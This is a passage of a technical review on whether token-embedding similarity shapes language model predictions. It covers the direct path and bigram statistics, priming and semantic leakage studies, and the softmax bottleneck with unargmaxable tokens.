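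One could still call a large dot product "closeness", but this kind of closeness differs from similarity. The older word2vec method trains two sets of vectors, input and output, to predict a word from the words around it, with no further layers in between. Most users discard the output set. Mitra, Nalisnick and colleagues (2016), in *A Dual Embedding Space Model for Document Ranking*, trained word2vec on about 619 million search queries and kept both sets. Among the input vectors, the nearest to "yale" were "harvard", "nyu" and "cornell". When they compared the input vector of "yale" with the output vectors, the nearest after "yale" itself were "faculty", "alumni" and "orientation". These words appear alongside "yale" but aren't similar to it, and because word2vec ignores word order, they need not come directly after it.

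Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, separate the two relations mathematically. Their table of what follows what has the entries

B_st = P(s) P(t | s) − P(s)/V,

where P(s) is the frequency of token s, P(t | s) is how often t comes next after s, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The first term is the frequency of the pair. The second is what that frequency would be if every token were equally likely to follow s. They prove that early in training the output matrix is close to a multiple of B: after k steps with learning rate η, it differs from kηB by at most 3k²η². The proof covers a simplified transformer that has attention but no multi-layer perceptrons and gives each token its own dimension. In that model the output matrix is the whole of the direct path, so this is a result about what the direct path learns first.

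Resemblance appears in a different table, BᵀB, where the entry for two tokens is large when the same tokens tend to come before both. Suppose a text repeats "red car red truck" forever. "Truck" never follows "car", so their entry in the first table is zero before the correction term. But "red" always precedes both words, so their entry in BᵀB is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, as high as the entry for "car" with itself.

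### The direct path in trained models

Even in an untied model, the direct path approximates the bigram table poorly, because it has to represent V × V entries using vectors of a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), a research note from the AI company Anthropic, examines a one-layer model with 4,096 tokens and 256 dimensions. A full bigram table for this model would have about 16.8 million entries, while its two sets of vectors hold about 2.1 million numbers.

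The note works through the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". In the direct path from "IN", the highest score goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That score is a side effect of the compression. It makes the model's predictions slightly worse when it has any effect, but the effect is rarely large because the other paths' scores outweigh it. None of the three paths (direct, attention and perceptron) ranks "E" first, but the model predicts it because all three score it fairly high. So the direct path's top-scoring token can be one that the model would never produce, even in an untied model, where the vectors could have stored the right one.

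Larger models predict the next token from the current one mostly in the first layer. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched trained GPT-2 and Pythia models for a small set of weights that would reproduce bigram predictions with all the other layer weights set to zero. They left the input and output vectors unchanged, so the direct path was always available. If that path had been enough, the search would have needed no layer weights, but the match with real bigram statistics kept improving up to roughly 10 million weights, regardless of model size. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the layer weights produced surprisals that had a correlation of 0.959 with those of a bigram model. The first perceptron layer contained more of these weights than any other part of the model.

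They also measured how far the hidden states rotate in GPT-2 large. For each layer, they fitted one linear map from the hidden states back to the input vectors and another forward to the final hidden states, then took the median angle by which each map rotates the states. Before the first layer, the angles were 0 degrees to the input and 70.5 degrees to the output. After it, they were 56.2 and 46.3 degrees. By this measure, one layer brought the state nearer to the next token than to the current one. When they removed the bigram weights from the full model, it repeated a single frequent token, whereas removing a random set of weights of the same size and layout had almost no effect.

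Tying does not appear to make a model's final prediction easier to recover from the current token's input vector, although it puts input and output vectors in the same space. Lopardo and colleagues fitted a tuned lens to the input vectors of the two OLMo-1B models to measure how well a linear correction can turn the current token's vector into the final prediction. The remaining error was about 9.2 bits in the tied model and 7.0 bits in the untied one. The two models were also trained on different versions of the data, so tying may not explain the whole gap.

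### Hu's test on generated text

*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, a preprint by Yuan-Chao Hu, checked what six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters actually write, rather than what their vectors could do. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20B and three others trained further on text from versions of the larger DeepSeek-R1.

For each model, Hu linked every pair of tokens whose input vectors had a cosine above a cutoff. No cutoff is correct in principle. Hu chose one slightly below the value at which the average token has one link, and this gave 1.4 to 2.6 links per token. Each model then continued nine prompts, with a simple, a moderate and a complex prompt on each of three topics (metallic glasses, machine learning and movies). This produced about 10,000 transitions per model from one token to the next. Hu counted how many of these transitions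 joined linked tokens, leaving out immediate repeats.

Few did. The share ranged from 0.07% in gpt-oss-20B to 9.1% in Qwen3-8B.

These percentages are hard to interpret on their own because they depend on the cutoff and on which words a text uses. A token with no links at the chosen cutoff, for example, can never count as a hit. Hu therefore shuffled the tokens of each run 1,000 times and counted again, to find the rate for the same words in random order. Suppose a model writes "cats and small dogs", and "cats" and "dogs" are the only linked pair. None of the three transitions is a link, so the real rate is 0%. Across all possible orders, one adjacent pair in six is "cats" and "dogs", so the shuffled rate is about 17%. If models moved from neighbour to neighbour, the rate would be higher in the real order than in the shuffled ones.

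The real order scored lower than the shuffled order in five of the six models. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which scored 9.1% against 8.4% for the shuffled order, but the 95% interval for its score (7.7% to 10.8%) includes the shuffled value. Two of its runs on movies got stuck repeating lists of titles and scored 23% and 33%. Of the 54 individual runs, 36 scored below the 95% range of their shuffled versions and three scored above it.

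Most runs used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Hu also made five runs each with Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20B that drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, at a temperature of 0.6, which favours the likelier tokens. On that one prompt, the exception disappeared. Qwen3-8B scored 5.3–7.5%, against 9.7–11.8% after shuffling, and gpt-oss-20B scored 0%, against 0.3–0.5% after shuffling.

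Hu attributes the real order's lower score to the way fluent text alternates between function words, punctuation and content words, which sit in different clusters. The lower score also makes sense because a large share of the links join spelling variants such as "run" and "Run", which writers rarely need in a row.

This is good evidence against claim (a) as a general account of how models choose the next token, but it has two limits. Hu compared input vectors with each other, while the direct path compares an input vector with output vectors, and models such as Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have separate input and output vectors. The hard cutoff also discards weaker similarities, so the results do not rule out that next tokens are slightly closer to the current one than expected by chance, at similarities below the cutoff.

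### Why the tokens of one text still cluster

Comparing Qwen3-8B's 9.1% only with the rate for random pairs of tokens might have given the opposite impression, that the model does move from neighbour to neighbour. Two random tokens from its vocabulary are linked about 0.0017% of the time, so 9.1% is more than 5,000 times the chance rate.

The shuffled texts also had rates far above chance, by a factor of about 400 in gpt-oss-20B and 1,900 to 4,900 in the other models. The excess therefore arises because tokens from the same text are often neighbours of one another, whatever their order. Hu concludes that the network can serve as a map on which to locate a text, but that it does not generate the text.

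Some of this clustering has ordinary causes. The tokens with the most links are nearly all punctuation, which every text reuses. Topic also matters. On average, 70% of the tokens that a model generated for one topic never appeared in its texts on the other two. One would expect any writer's vocabulary to change between topics as different as metallic glasses and movies.

Repetition probably also distorts the figures. Hu gave the models raw text without a chat template, the formatting that marks the user's and the model's turns. Qwen3's developers advise against greedy decoding because it can cause endless repetition. In one run of 2,048 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B used only 45 different tokens. When a text repeats a short loop, any linked pair in the loop is counted on every pass, while a loop without one scores zero throughout. The 10,000 transitions per model therefore amount to fewer than 10,000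 independent observations. Hu's confidence intervals partly account for this by resampling blocks of 50 transitions.

### Removing the links

The tests so far are correlational. Hu's edit of Qwen3-8B, described earlier, tested whether the links have any effect by turning every input vector about 8 degrees, either away from its neighbours (the targeted edit) or in a random direction. It replaced each input vector e with

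|e| (0.99 ê + 0.141 v),

where ê is the vector of length 1 in the direction of e, and v, also of length 1 and perpendicular to ê, sets the direction of the turn. The output vectors stayed as they were.

The effect of a small turn on the links depends on its direction. Take two tokens with a cosine of 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees, that have no other neighbours. If each turns 8 degrees directly away from the other, the angle grows to about 69 degrees and the cosine drops to 0.35. If each instead turns 8 degrees in a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the turns are almost perpendicular to everything else, so they only multiply the cosine by about 0.99 × 0.99, which leaves it at 0.59. This is how the targeted edit could delete 92% of the links while the random one deleted 9%.

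The two edited models matched in repetition and settling depth, and also in how often their texts followed the original links and how concentrated those texts were on the network. If the links guided generation, deleting ten times as many of them should have changed at least one of these measures.

However, Hu used only two prompts, and all four measures are statistics of whole texts, so two models could match on all of them even if one answered "Paris" and the other "London". The study lacks the most relevant comparison, which is how often the two versions pick the same token after the same prompt and how far the logits of rival answers move. The targeted edit also only weakened the similarity between neighbours, since a cosine of 0.35 is below the cutoff in this example but still far above that of a typical pair. The results come from a single-author preprint that no other group appears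 to have replicated.

Another comparison in Hu's data avoids some of these problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is Llama-3.1-8B after further training on DeepSeek-R1's text. That training barely changed the input vectors, with an average cosine of 0.988 between a token's old and new vectors. Yet in runs of 2,048 tokens, the original model used 45 different tokens and the retrained model used 311. Because the input vectors are so similar, the difference most likely comes from the layers or the output vectors.

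## Whether prompts pull answers toward similar words

A token can resemble the prompt without resembling the token just before it. In "The koala climbed down and ate the eucalyptus", "eucalyptus" is related to "koala", which is six words earlier. Claim (b), that answers resemble the words of the prompt, covers such cases because it compares a candidate with the whole context. It has much better support than claim (a), but little of that support involves a model's own token vectors.

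### Surprisal and similarity

The correlation of −0.48 mentioned earlier, between a word's surprisal in GPT-2 and its similarity to the words before it, comes from Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2021), in *Different kinds of cognitive plausibility*. They wanted to know why transformers predict the brain's response to unexpected words better than older recurrent networks do. In terms of logits, a word's surprisal is

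S = −ln p_t = ln Σ exp(z_s) − z_t.

Dividing by ln 2 converts surprisal to bits, so a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 has 10 bits. The right-hand side includes the logits of all other tokens, so a word's surprisal can rise even if its own logit stays the same.

The test set had 290 sentence frames, each completed with four different words. For example, "It's hard to admit when one is" ended with "wrong", "incorrect", "lonely" or "screened". In a recurrent network of about 1 billion parameters, the same correlation was −0.20. It accounts for 4% of the variation in surprisal, compared with 23% in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2.

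The similarities came from each model's own fixed vectors. GPT-2 also uses these vectors for scoring because it is a tied model. The choice of sentences may have inflated the figure, because a quarter of the completions were deliberately implausible, and such words are likely to be both surprising and unrelated to their context.

Later work on GPT-3 found correlations of −0.46 and −0.61, which account for 21% and 37% of the variation. It measured similarity with GloVe and fastText, two sets of word vectors that GPT-3 never used. A correlation of this size can therefore be found without using the model's own vectors.

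### Similarity during training

Common words and stock phrases might account for the whole correlation. Michaelov, Roger Levy and Benjamin Bergen tested this on 1,418 saved versions of language models in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025). The models include Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters, GPT-2 models of two sizes, and 18 small models that the researchers trained themselves. These 18 cover three designs: the transformer, the state-space model Mamba and the modern recurrent network RWKV.

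The test words came from web sentences that appear in none of the models' training data. For about 78,000 of them, a linear regression predicted the log-probability that a model gave the word from three quantities:

- the logarithm of the word's frequency in the training text;
- the logarithm of its 5-gram probability, which is how often it follows the preceding four words (or fewer, if that sequence never occurs);
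- the cosine between its fastText vector and the average fastText vector of its context.

Each quantity gets a weight, which measures its link with the model's predictions when the other two stay fixed.

The weights changed in the same order in every model. Early in training, the frequency and similarity weights rose together from near zero, while the 5-gram weight dipped slightly below zero. Then the frequency weight fell and the 5-gram weight climbed, while the similarity weight dipped slightly under one version of the fastText vectors. After that, all three levelled off, and the similarity weight stayed positive to the end.

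According to the paper's abstract, the three quantities explain up to 98% of the variation in predictions. That figure comes from the early peak, when most of the fit was due to word frequency rather than similarity. The fit then dropped, though it stayed above 50% even in the largest models.

The positive weight for similarity is better evidence than a raw correlation, but the control for phrases covers only the previous four words. If "France" comes eight words before "Paris", the 5-gram count misses the connection and the similarity measure captures it. The apparent effect of similarity could therefore reflect words that occur together over longer distances. The agreement between designs also suggests that the pattern comes from the text. From step 80 of training onward, the log-probabilities of the three small designs correlated at 0.93 or higher, although Mamba and RWKV have no transformer-style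 attention.

### Related words as primes

Unlike correlational studies, which take each sentence as it is, priming experiments change one word and keep the rest, which shows whether that word affects the answer. Priming comes from psychology, where people respond faster to "pilot" after reading "airplane" than after "table".

Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, tried this on BERT, a 2018 model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. They placed either "airplane." or "table." before "I wanted to become a ___" and compared the surprisal of "pilot":

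facilitation = S(pilot after "table") − S(pilot after "airplane").

A positive value means the related word helped. They used 2,112 such triples, each in 11 sentences that ranged from open-ended to highly predictable. They rated each sentence's predictability by averaging the probabilities that two sizes of BERT assigned to their most probable filler.

Related words raised an answer's probability most when the sentence left the answer open. When the sentence already pointed to one answer, they often made that answer less likely. With "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast", the larger BERT gave "bacon" a probability of 78% after the unrelated word "meteorite". After "pork", its most likely answer was "eggs" at 20%, and "bacon" fell out of the top five. The vectors of "pork" and "bacon" are the same in every sentence, so their similarity cannot by itself explain why a related word makes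 an answer more likely in some sentences and less likely in others.

The type of relation between the words also mattered. In the neutral sentence "the last word of this sentence is ___", the strongest primes were synonyms, antonyms and members of the same category, such as "sofa" for "bed". Words from the same situation, such as "court" and "judge", had weaker effects. This favours similarity as the explanation, since synonyms and antonyms occur in similar contexts and should have close vectors. But Misra and colleagues point out that such words may also appear together more often in BERT's training text.

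Some priming involves sentence constructions, which no single token's vector represents. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) tested seven models on choices between constructions, such as "gave the book to the girl" and "gave the girl the book". The models used each construction more often after a sentence of the same form than without one, though the effects were mostly small to medium.

### Misleading primes

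A related word can also displace a correct answer. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, took factual questions that the larger BERT model had answered correctly and put a wrong word in front of them. The model completed "Birds can ___" with "fly", but it completed "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk". If the paper's log-probabilities are natural logarithms, the probability of "talk" rose from about 6% to 82%.

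They compared four kinds of misleading word. The accuracy figures below are for their largest group, 7,034 facts that BERT had answered correctly without the added word.

| Added word | Example before "Munich is located in ___" | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | Dinosaurs? | 22.1 |
| Correct answer to another question of the same type | Somalia? | 48.3 |
| Wrong answer that BERT already ranked highly | Prussia? | 59.9 |
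| The same, followed by 20 neutral sentences | Prussia? | 41.2 |

The effect was even larger for places of birth, where a highly ranked wrong answer reduced accuracy by 99.5 points on 386 facts. Kassner and Schütze suggest that BERT answers largely by matching the question to similar text rather than by recalling facts.

A simpler explanation for much of this is that BERT copies the misleading word, which is itself the wrong answer. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) shows that such copying is common and calls it contextual entrainment. Language models give higher logits to tokens that have already appeared in the prompt, even random ones. A token is trivially similar to itself, so copying doesn't show whether a prompt also raises the logits of other tokens that are merely similar.

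A few of the examples go beyond copying. The top three answers to "Lexus is owned by ___" were "Toyota", "Renault" and "Nissan". With "Microsoft?" added before the prompt, "Microsoft" came first and "Google" second, although "Google" was not in the prompt.

### Semantic leakage

Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, looked for this effect in models that write free text. GPT-4o continued "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver", and "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" with "eucalyptus leaves". The researchers call this semantic leakage, because a concept in the prompt influences an answer it should have no bearing on.

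They wrote 109 prompts of this kind and paired each with a control that left the concept out, such as "His favorite food is". They used a separate embedding model to measure which of the two answers was closer in meaning to the concept. A pair scored 1 if the answer to the full prompt was closer, 0 if the control answer was, and 0.5 for a tie. The Leak-Rate is the average score as a percentage, and 50% means no leakage.

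All 13 models tested, from the GPT and Llama families, scored well above 50%. Scores depended heavily on the embedding model used to measure similarity. GPT-4 scored 61.2% with one and 84.4% with another. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 66.7% with two human raters, somewhat below its 71.2–77.3% with the automatic measures.

Leak-Rates are easy to misread as the share of answers that leak. If a share p of the pairs leak and the others split evenly, then

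Leak-Rate = 50% + p/2.

A rate of 66.7% therefore corresponds to leakage in about a third of the pairs. The measure also counts a slightly closer answer the same as a much closer one.

Copying cannot explain all of the leakage. When the concept appeared in Chinese or Hebrew and the rest of the prompt in English, human raters found leakage in GPT-4o at rates similar to those in English, even though an English answer could not repeat the foreign token. Idioms also leaked. After a prompt in which a woman "got cold feet" before speaking and was later injured, GPT-4 placed the injury in her ankle.

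"Koala" and "eucalyptus" are associated rather than similar in the usual sense. In Mitra and colleagues' word2vec experiment, "yale" was associated with "faculty" in this way, while the word similar to it was "harvard". Association also links a firefighter to the favourite song "Ring of Fire" and a postman to "Signed, Sealed, Delivered". Many of the clearest cases of leakage are of this kind, and a list of the prompt word's nearest neighbours might not contain the answer.

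### Tests on later models

The BERT results are old, and the models in the leakage paper date from 2024 or earlier. Later studies have found leakage in newer models, but most of those models were small.

In *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, Smilga (2025) ran the 109 prompts on four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One of the two automatic measures gave Leak-Rates of 69%, 75%, 83% and 75%, from smallest to largest. The peak at 3 billion parameters is misleading, because on Smilga's own colour prompts that model often repeated the wording it was given. After "tangerine orange icing", for example, it described the candles as "tangerine orange" too. The smallest models leaked less partly because they wrote the same continuation whatever colour the earlier sentence contained.

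It is unclear how leakage changes with model size because findings conflict. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) found that the leakage rate fell as Llama base models grew, from 0.83 to 0.69 on one dataset. Copying from the prompt may obscure the effect of size. *Better and Worse with Scale*, by Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, found that larger models in two families were better at ignoring false claims in a prompt but worse at ignoring irrelevant tokens.

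The most recent replication, *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026), tests whether leakage could be just a poor guess about one person, since someone who likes yellow might really be a little more likely to drive a school bus. The study therefore links the concept to one person and has the model complete a sentence about another, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than when the prompt was about one person. The newest of the nine was Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, so the result may not carry over to the strongest models of 2026. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) extends the method to words that a model is told to hide.

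Chen and colleagues also measured next-token probabilities, which bear more directly on claim (b) than the meaning of a finished phrase does. After a sentence such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store," they compared the total probability of "She", "Female" and their variants with that of "He", "Male" and their variants. A control sentence mentioned no store. Across four base models, the stereotyped concept shifted the log-odds in the stereotyped direction by an average of 0.66, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9. When the person shopped at the store instead of walking past it, the shift was 0.81, or a factor of about 2.2.

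Fixed word vectors predicted the direction of these shifts very well. In GloVe, all 124 concepts were closer to words for the gender that their stereotype suggested. When the concept was only part of the scene, the models' odds shifted toward that gender for 119 of them. This may be the strongest result for claim (b), but the concepts were chosen for their strong stereotypes, and the test covered only a choice between two groups of words. As with GPT-3, the vectors were not the models' own.

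### Other ways to produce the effect

These experiments show that a related word in the prompt can change the answer, but not that the change happens because the word's fixed vector lies near the answer's vector.

The most obvious alternative explanation is again co-occurrence, because training text mentions koalas and eucalyptus together. Gonen and colleagues attribute leakage to such learned associations. Terra Blevins, a coauthor, gives the same explanation in Northeastern University's *Why and how AI chatbots are leaking our own information back to us*, where she traces social biases in models to correlations in the training data.

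Attention provides a way for such an association to reach the answer. When an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, reads an earlier word s in the first layer, it adds a transformed copy of that word's vector to the state at the last position. Leaving normalisation and later layers aside, this changes the logit of token t by

α u_t · (W e_s),

where α is how strongly the head attends to s and W is a learned matrix. Suppose that "koala" has the input vector (1, 0), "eucalyptus" the output vector (0, 1) and "wombat" the output vector (1, 0). By raw similarity to "koala", "wombat" scores 1 and "eucalyptus" 0. If W turns vectors by 90 degrees, then W e_s = (0, 1). With α = 0.5, "eucalyptus" gains 0.5 and "wombat" gains nothing.

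Token-embedding similarity could still play a smaller part. If "panda" has almost the same input vector as "koala", the attention head that makes "eucalyptus" more likely after "koala" will have almost the same effect after "panda", even if few training texts mention pandas and eucalyptus together. The similarity would then spread an association from one prompt word to its neighbours, but the model's layers would determine what the association was.

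### Experiments that would separate them

Researchers could separate the effects of similarity and co-occurrence by training a small model on artificial text. Two invented words, "blick" and "dax", would fill the same places in the same kinds of sentence but never appear in the same document. Two others, "wug" and "fep", would appear in the same documents but never fill similar places. If "blick" then raised the probability of "dax", co-occurrence could not be the reason. If only the second pair showed this effect, there would be little reason to attribute it to similarity.

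Even a positive result for "blick" would not show that the effect depends on similar input vectors, because the layers might compute the similarity. To test this, an experimenter could train a model with frozen random input vectors, then measure priming or leakage. If "koala" still raised the probability of "eucalyptus" as much as it does in an ordinary model, the effect would not require similar input vectors. A test that needs no training would be to repeat Hu's rotation of Qwen3-8B on priming or leakage prompts and record the logits of the related answers.

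Some researchers have intervened on attention instead. *Llama See, Llama Do* identified attention heads associated with entrainment and set their outputs to zero. This greatly weakened the effect and moved the models' answers toward what they would have been without the distracting text. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related method to look for the smallest set of heads whose removal stops sentence-level entrainment. These experiments support the view that models copy through attention. They do not change the token vectors, so they do not test whether similarity between the vectors of different words contributes to entrainment.

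None of the priming and leakage studies described here changed a model's token vectors or separated the effect of similarity from that of co-occurrence in the training text. They therefore do not provide the direct causal evidence that *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* found missing.

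## What similarity between rival answers constrains

Claim (c) was that rival answers with similar output vectors receive similar scores. Unlike (a) and (b), this claim follows partly from the scoring rule alone. That part holds for every prompt and for any model that scores tokens by a dot product.

### The largest possible gap

Subtracting one logit from the other gives

z_a − z_b = h · (u_a − u_b).

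A dot product cannot be larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

|z_a − z_b| ≤ |h| |u_a − u_b|.

If both output vectors have length 1, the distance between them is √(2 − 2c), where c is their cosine. For a hidden state of length 10, the limits are:

| Cosine between the answers | Distance | Largest logit gap | Largest odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 14.14 | 1.4 million to 1 |
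| 0.6 | 0.89 | 8.94 | 7,700 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 4.47 | 87 to 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 1.41 | 4 to 1 |

The similarity between two answers' embeddings limits how much more likely one can be than the other, but the hidden state determines which is more likely. The limit is the same in both directions. At a cosine of 0.9, one hidden state could make "Paris" 87 times as likely as "London", and another could make "London" 87 times as likely as "Paris".

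The limit also depends on vector length. Doubling the length of h doubles the largest gap, which squares the odds, so at a cosine of 0.99 they rise from 4:1 to about 17:1. A cosine reported without lengths is therefore a poor guide to the limit. Adding a constant vector to every output vector would also change the cosine but not the limit.

A model will rarely reach the limit, because h would have to point exactly along u_a − u_b. At a cosine of 0.9, that direction is 77 degrees from u_a. The logits would be 2.2 for a and −2.2 for b, and any third token with a logit above 2.2 would be more likely than either. If h points along u_a instead, the logits are 10 and 9, and the odds favor a by only 2.7 to 1. An h between these two directions, 26 degrees from u_a, gives logits of 9 and 6.2 and odds of 16 to 1.

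So if a token's logit is high enough to beat the whole vocabulary, its neighbours' logits must also be fairly high. With these lengths, if a has a logit of 9, b cannot score below 6.2, while a token whose output vector is perpendicular to a's could score as low as −4.4.

### More tokens than dimensions

The output vectors also constrain logits across the whole vocabulary. Suppose a model has 100,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, and a set of 4,096 tokens has output vectors that span the space. Every other token's output vector is a weighted sum of the vectors in that set. For any hidden state, its logit is the same weighted sum of the set's logits, so those 4,096 logits determine the other 95,904.

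*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) named this constraint and stated it in terms of rank. If a table holds a model's logits, with one row per context and one column per token, its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) cannot exceed the number of dimensions d. Turning logits into log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every logit in a row, which can raise the rank by at most 1. If the table of true log-probabilities has a rank above d + 1, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context, however good its layers are.

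In the invented two-dimensional model, suppose "Lyon" has the output vector (1, 0), halfway between "Paris" at (1, 0.5) and "London" at (1, −0.5). Its logit is then always the average of theirs, so no hidden state can give Lyon a higher logit than both. For the prompt about France, with h = (2, 3), the logits are 3.5 for Paris, 2 for Lyon and 0.5 for London.

A hidden state also cannot split the probability evenly between Paris and London and leave Lyon out. When Paris and London are equally likely, Lyon is just as likely, so each gets at most a third of the probability. Chang and McCallum (2022) described this kind of problem, in which a single hidden state cannot be close to several output vectors that are far apart without also being close to whatever lies between them.

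### Tokens that can never rank first

Lyon is an extreme case of the effect that *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) analyses. The convex hull of a set of output vectors is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. A vector inside the hull is a weighted average of vectors on its surface, so its logit is a weighted average of theirs, and at least one of theirs must be higher. A token whose vector lies inside the hull can therefore never be the model's top choice, and its probability is always below one half.

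Closeness to another token's output vector cannot by itself stop a token from ever scoring highest. If all output vectors had the same length, every token would score highest when the hidden state h pointed straight at its vector, even if another vector had a cosine similarity of 0.99 to it. Tokens with short vectors are at risk, and Demeter and colleagues note that infrequent words often have them. Their example is "America" after "the United States of", where a rare word completes a common phrase.

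They looked for such words in small recurrent language models with 50, 100 and 200 dimensions. The standard algorithm for finding a convex hull was too slow above ten dimensions, so they used an approximate detector. It flagged 6,155 words as interior in one 50-dimensional model and 2,064 in the 200-dimensional version. They tuned the detector separately for each model so that it would flag at least 1,000 words, which makes these counts rough.

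The flagged words did get very little probability. Each word was scored by the highest probability the model gave it anywhere in the training text, and the 500 highest scores were averaged. With 200 dimensions, this average was 0.11% for flagged words and 99% for other words. A simple model based on counts of three-word sequences reached 12.5% for the flagged words, so some contexts in the training text justified a higher probability. In a second type of model, the average for flagged words rose from 0.4% with 50 dimensions to 40% with 200, which suggests that the effect weakens as dimensions are added.

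Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, replaced the approximate detector with an exact test. For a token t, they asked whether any hidden state satisfies

(u_s − u_t) · h < 0 for every other token s.

If a model also adds a constant to each logit, the test includes it. To save time, a quick search started with h = u_t. If another token won, the search reflected h across the boundary between the two tokens and tried again. Only tokens that still hadn't won after thousands of these steps went to a slower method that gives a definite answer.

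In all seven language models tested, including GPT-2 and BERT, every token could rank first. Thirteen of 143 translation models had at least one blocked token, meaning one that could never rank first, and all 13 came from one group of 32 models with 512 dimensions. Nearly all of the blocked tokens were single characters or garbled fragments. The only two word stems were "erecti" and most of a Russian word for "preliminary", both rare by-products of how the tokenizer splits text. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) ran the same code on two more language models and found no blocked tokens.

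These tests do not cover the largest current models, but a simulation suggests that blocked tokens should be rare in them too. With random output vectors for 10,000 tokens, Grivas and colleagues expected no blocked tokens beyond about 30 dimensions. Current models have vocabularies around ten times larger, but their vectors have thousands of dimensions.

A token that could rank first in principle may never do so, because the layers may never produce a hidden state that puts it first. Even when any token could come first, the bottleneck can restrict which tokens come second or third. With four tokens and two dimensions, for example, only 12 of the 24 possible rankings can occur.

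### How much this limits the leading answers

Recent theory suggests that the bottleneck does little to restrict which tokens can take the top few places. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token in any context the right probability, to any precision and for any vocabulary size. If all the output vectors lie on a circle, for example, the most likely token is the one whose vector h points at, and making h longer raises its probability.

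Ties are harder to represent because, on the circle, two tokens can share first place only if they are next to each other. Any token between them would score higher. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) finds that a model needs 2k dimensions to represent every possible set of k equally likely next tokens. Allowing any two tokens to tie therefore takes 4 dimensions, and a model with 4,096 dimensions could handle sets of up to 2,048.

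That result assumes ideally placed output vectors and layers that produce exactly the right hidden state. When the hidden states contain small errors, Zucchet and colleagues' guarantee requires more dimensions, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of V/k, where V is the vocabulary size. Training might also place the output vectors less favourably. However, Basri and Jacobs (2026) show in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that even random output vectors allow accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. They question whether the bottleneck significantly limits large language models.

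Godey and Artzi argue that having a hidden state much smaller than the vocabulary mainly harms training. Each training example implies a correction to the logit of every token in the vocabulary, but that correction must pass through the smaller space of the hidden state before it reaches the layers. In five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, this step reduced the correction's size by 95–99%.

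The researchers trained eight models with identical layers and about 2 billion parameters, restricting the output step to between 32 and 4,096 dimensions. The 4,096-dimension model needed 700 million tokens of text to match what the 32-dimension model achieved with 11 billion. They also trained a model with 576 dimensions on an artificial language in which every text repeats a single token. Two dimensions are enough for this task in principle, but with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens the model failed to learn it properly at any learning rate they tried. Training can therefore fail to produce predictions that the output vectors allow.

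### The answers behind the leaders

If the top-ranked token raises the scores of tokens with similar output vectors, some of the tokens ranked just below it may be there because of that similarity and not because they fit the question. Peng, An and Shang (2025) tested this directly in *Correlation and Navigation in the Vocabulary Key Representation Space of Language Models*.

In one example, a model is asked for black and white animals and is about to write the first token of its answer. "P" ranks first and leads to "Panda". "Q" ranks fourth and leads to "Quokka", a brown marsupial. The first tokens of "Racoon" and "Skunk", both good answers, rank only 42nd and 43rd. Single capital letters have similar output vectors because they appear in similar places in text, so a hidden state that gives "P" a high score also gives "Q" a high score.

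The main experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 60 requests of this kind. Twelve asked about broad categories, such as scientists and food, and the other 48 asked about narrower versions, such as computer scientists, with four for each broad category. Peng and colleagues first sorted all the model's output vectors into 1,024 clusters by distance. One cluster contained the capital letters, one contained numbers, and one contained words of praise such as "wonderful" and "amazing". Others had no obvious theme.

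For each request, they took the 100 most probable first tokens and let the model complete an answer from each one. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was correct, and a manual check of 600 of its judgments put its accuracy at about 95%. They then divided the tokens ranked 11 to 100 into those that shared a cluster with a top-10 token and those that did not. The two groups were similar in size.

Tokens that shared a cluster with a top-10 token ranked higher but led to correct answers less often in all 12 category groups. The table shows the widest, narrowest and average gaps in accuracy.

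| Category group | Correct, shares a top-10 token's cluster | Correct, other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomical objects | 49.2% | 71.8% |
| TV channels | 60.3% | 63.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 63.5% | 71.2% |

Tokens that shared a cluster had an average rank of about 53, and the others averaged 58. This six-place difference is small next to the range of 90, so the clusters moderately shift the order of the middle ranks but do not determine it.

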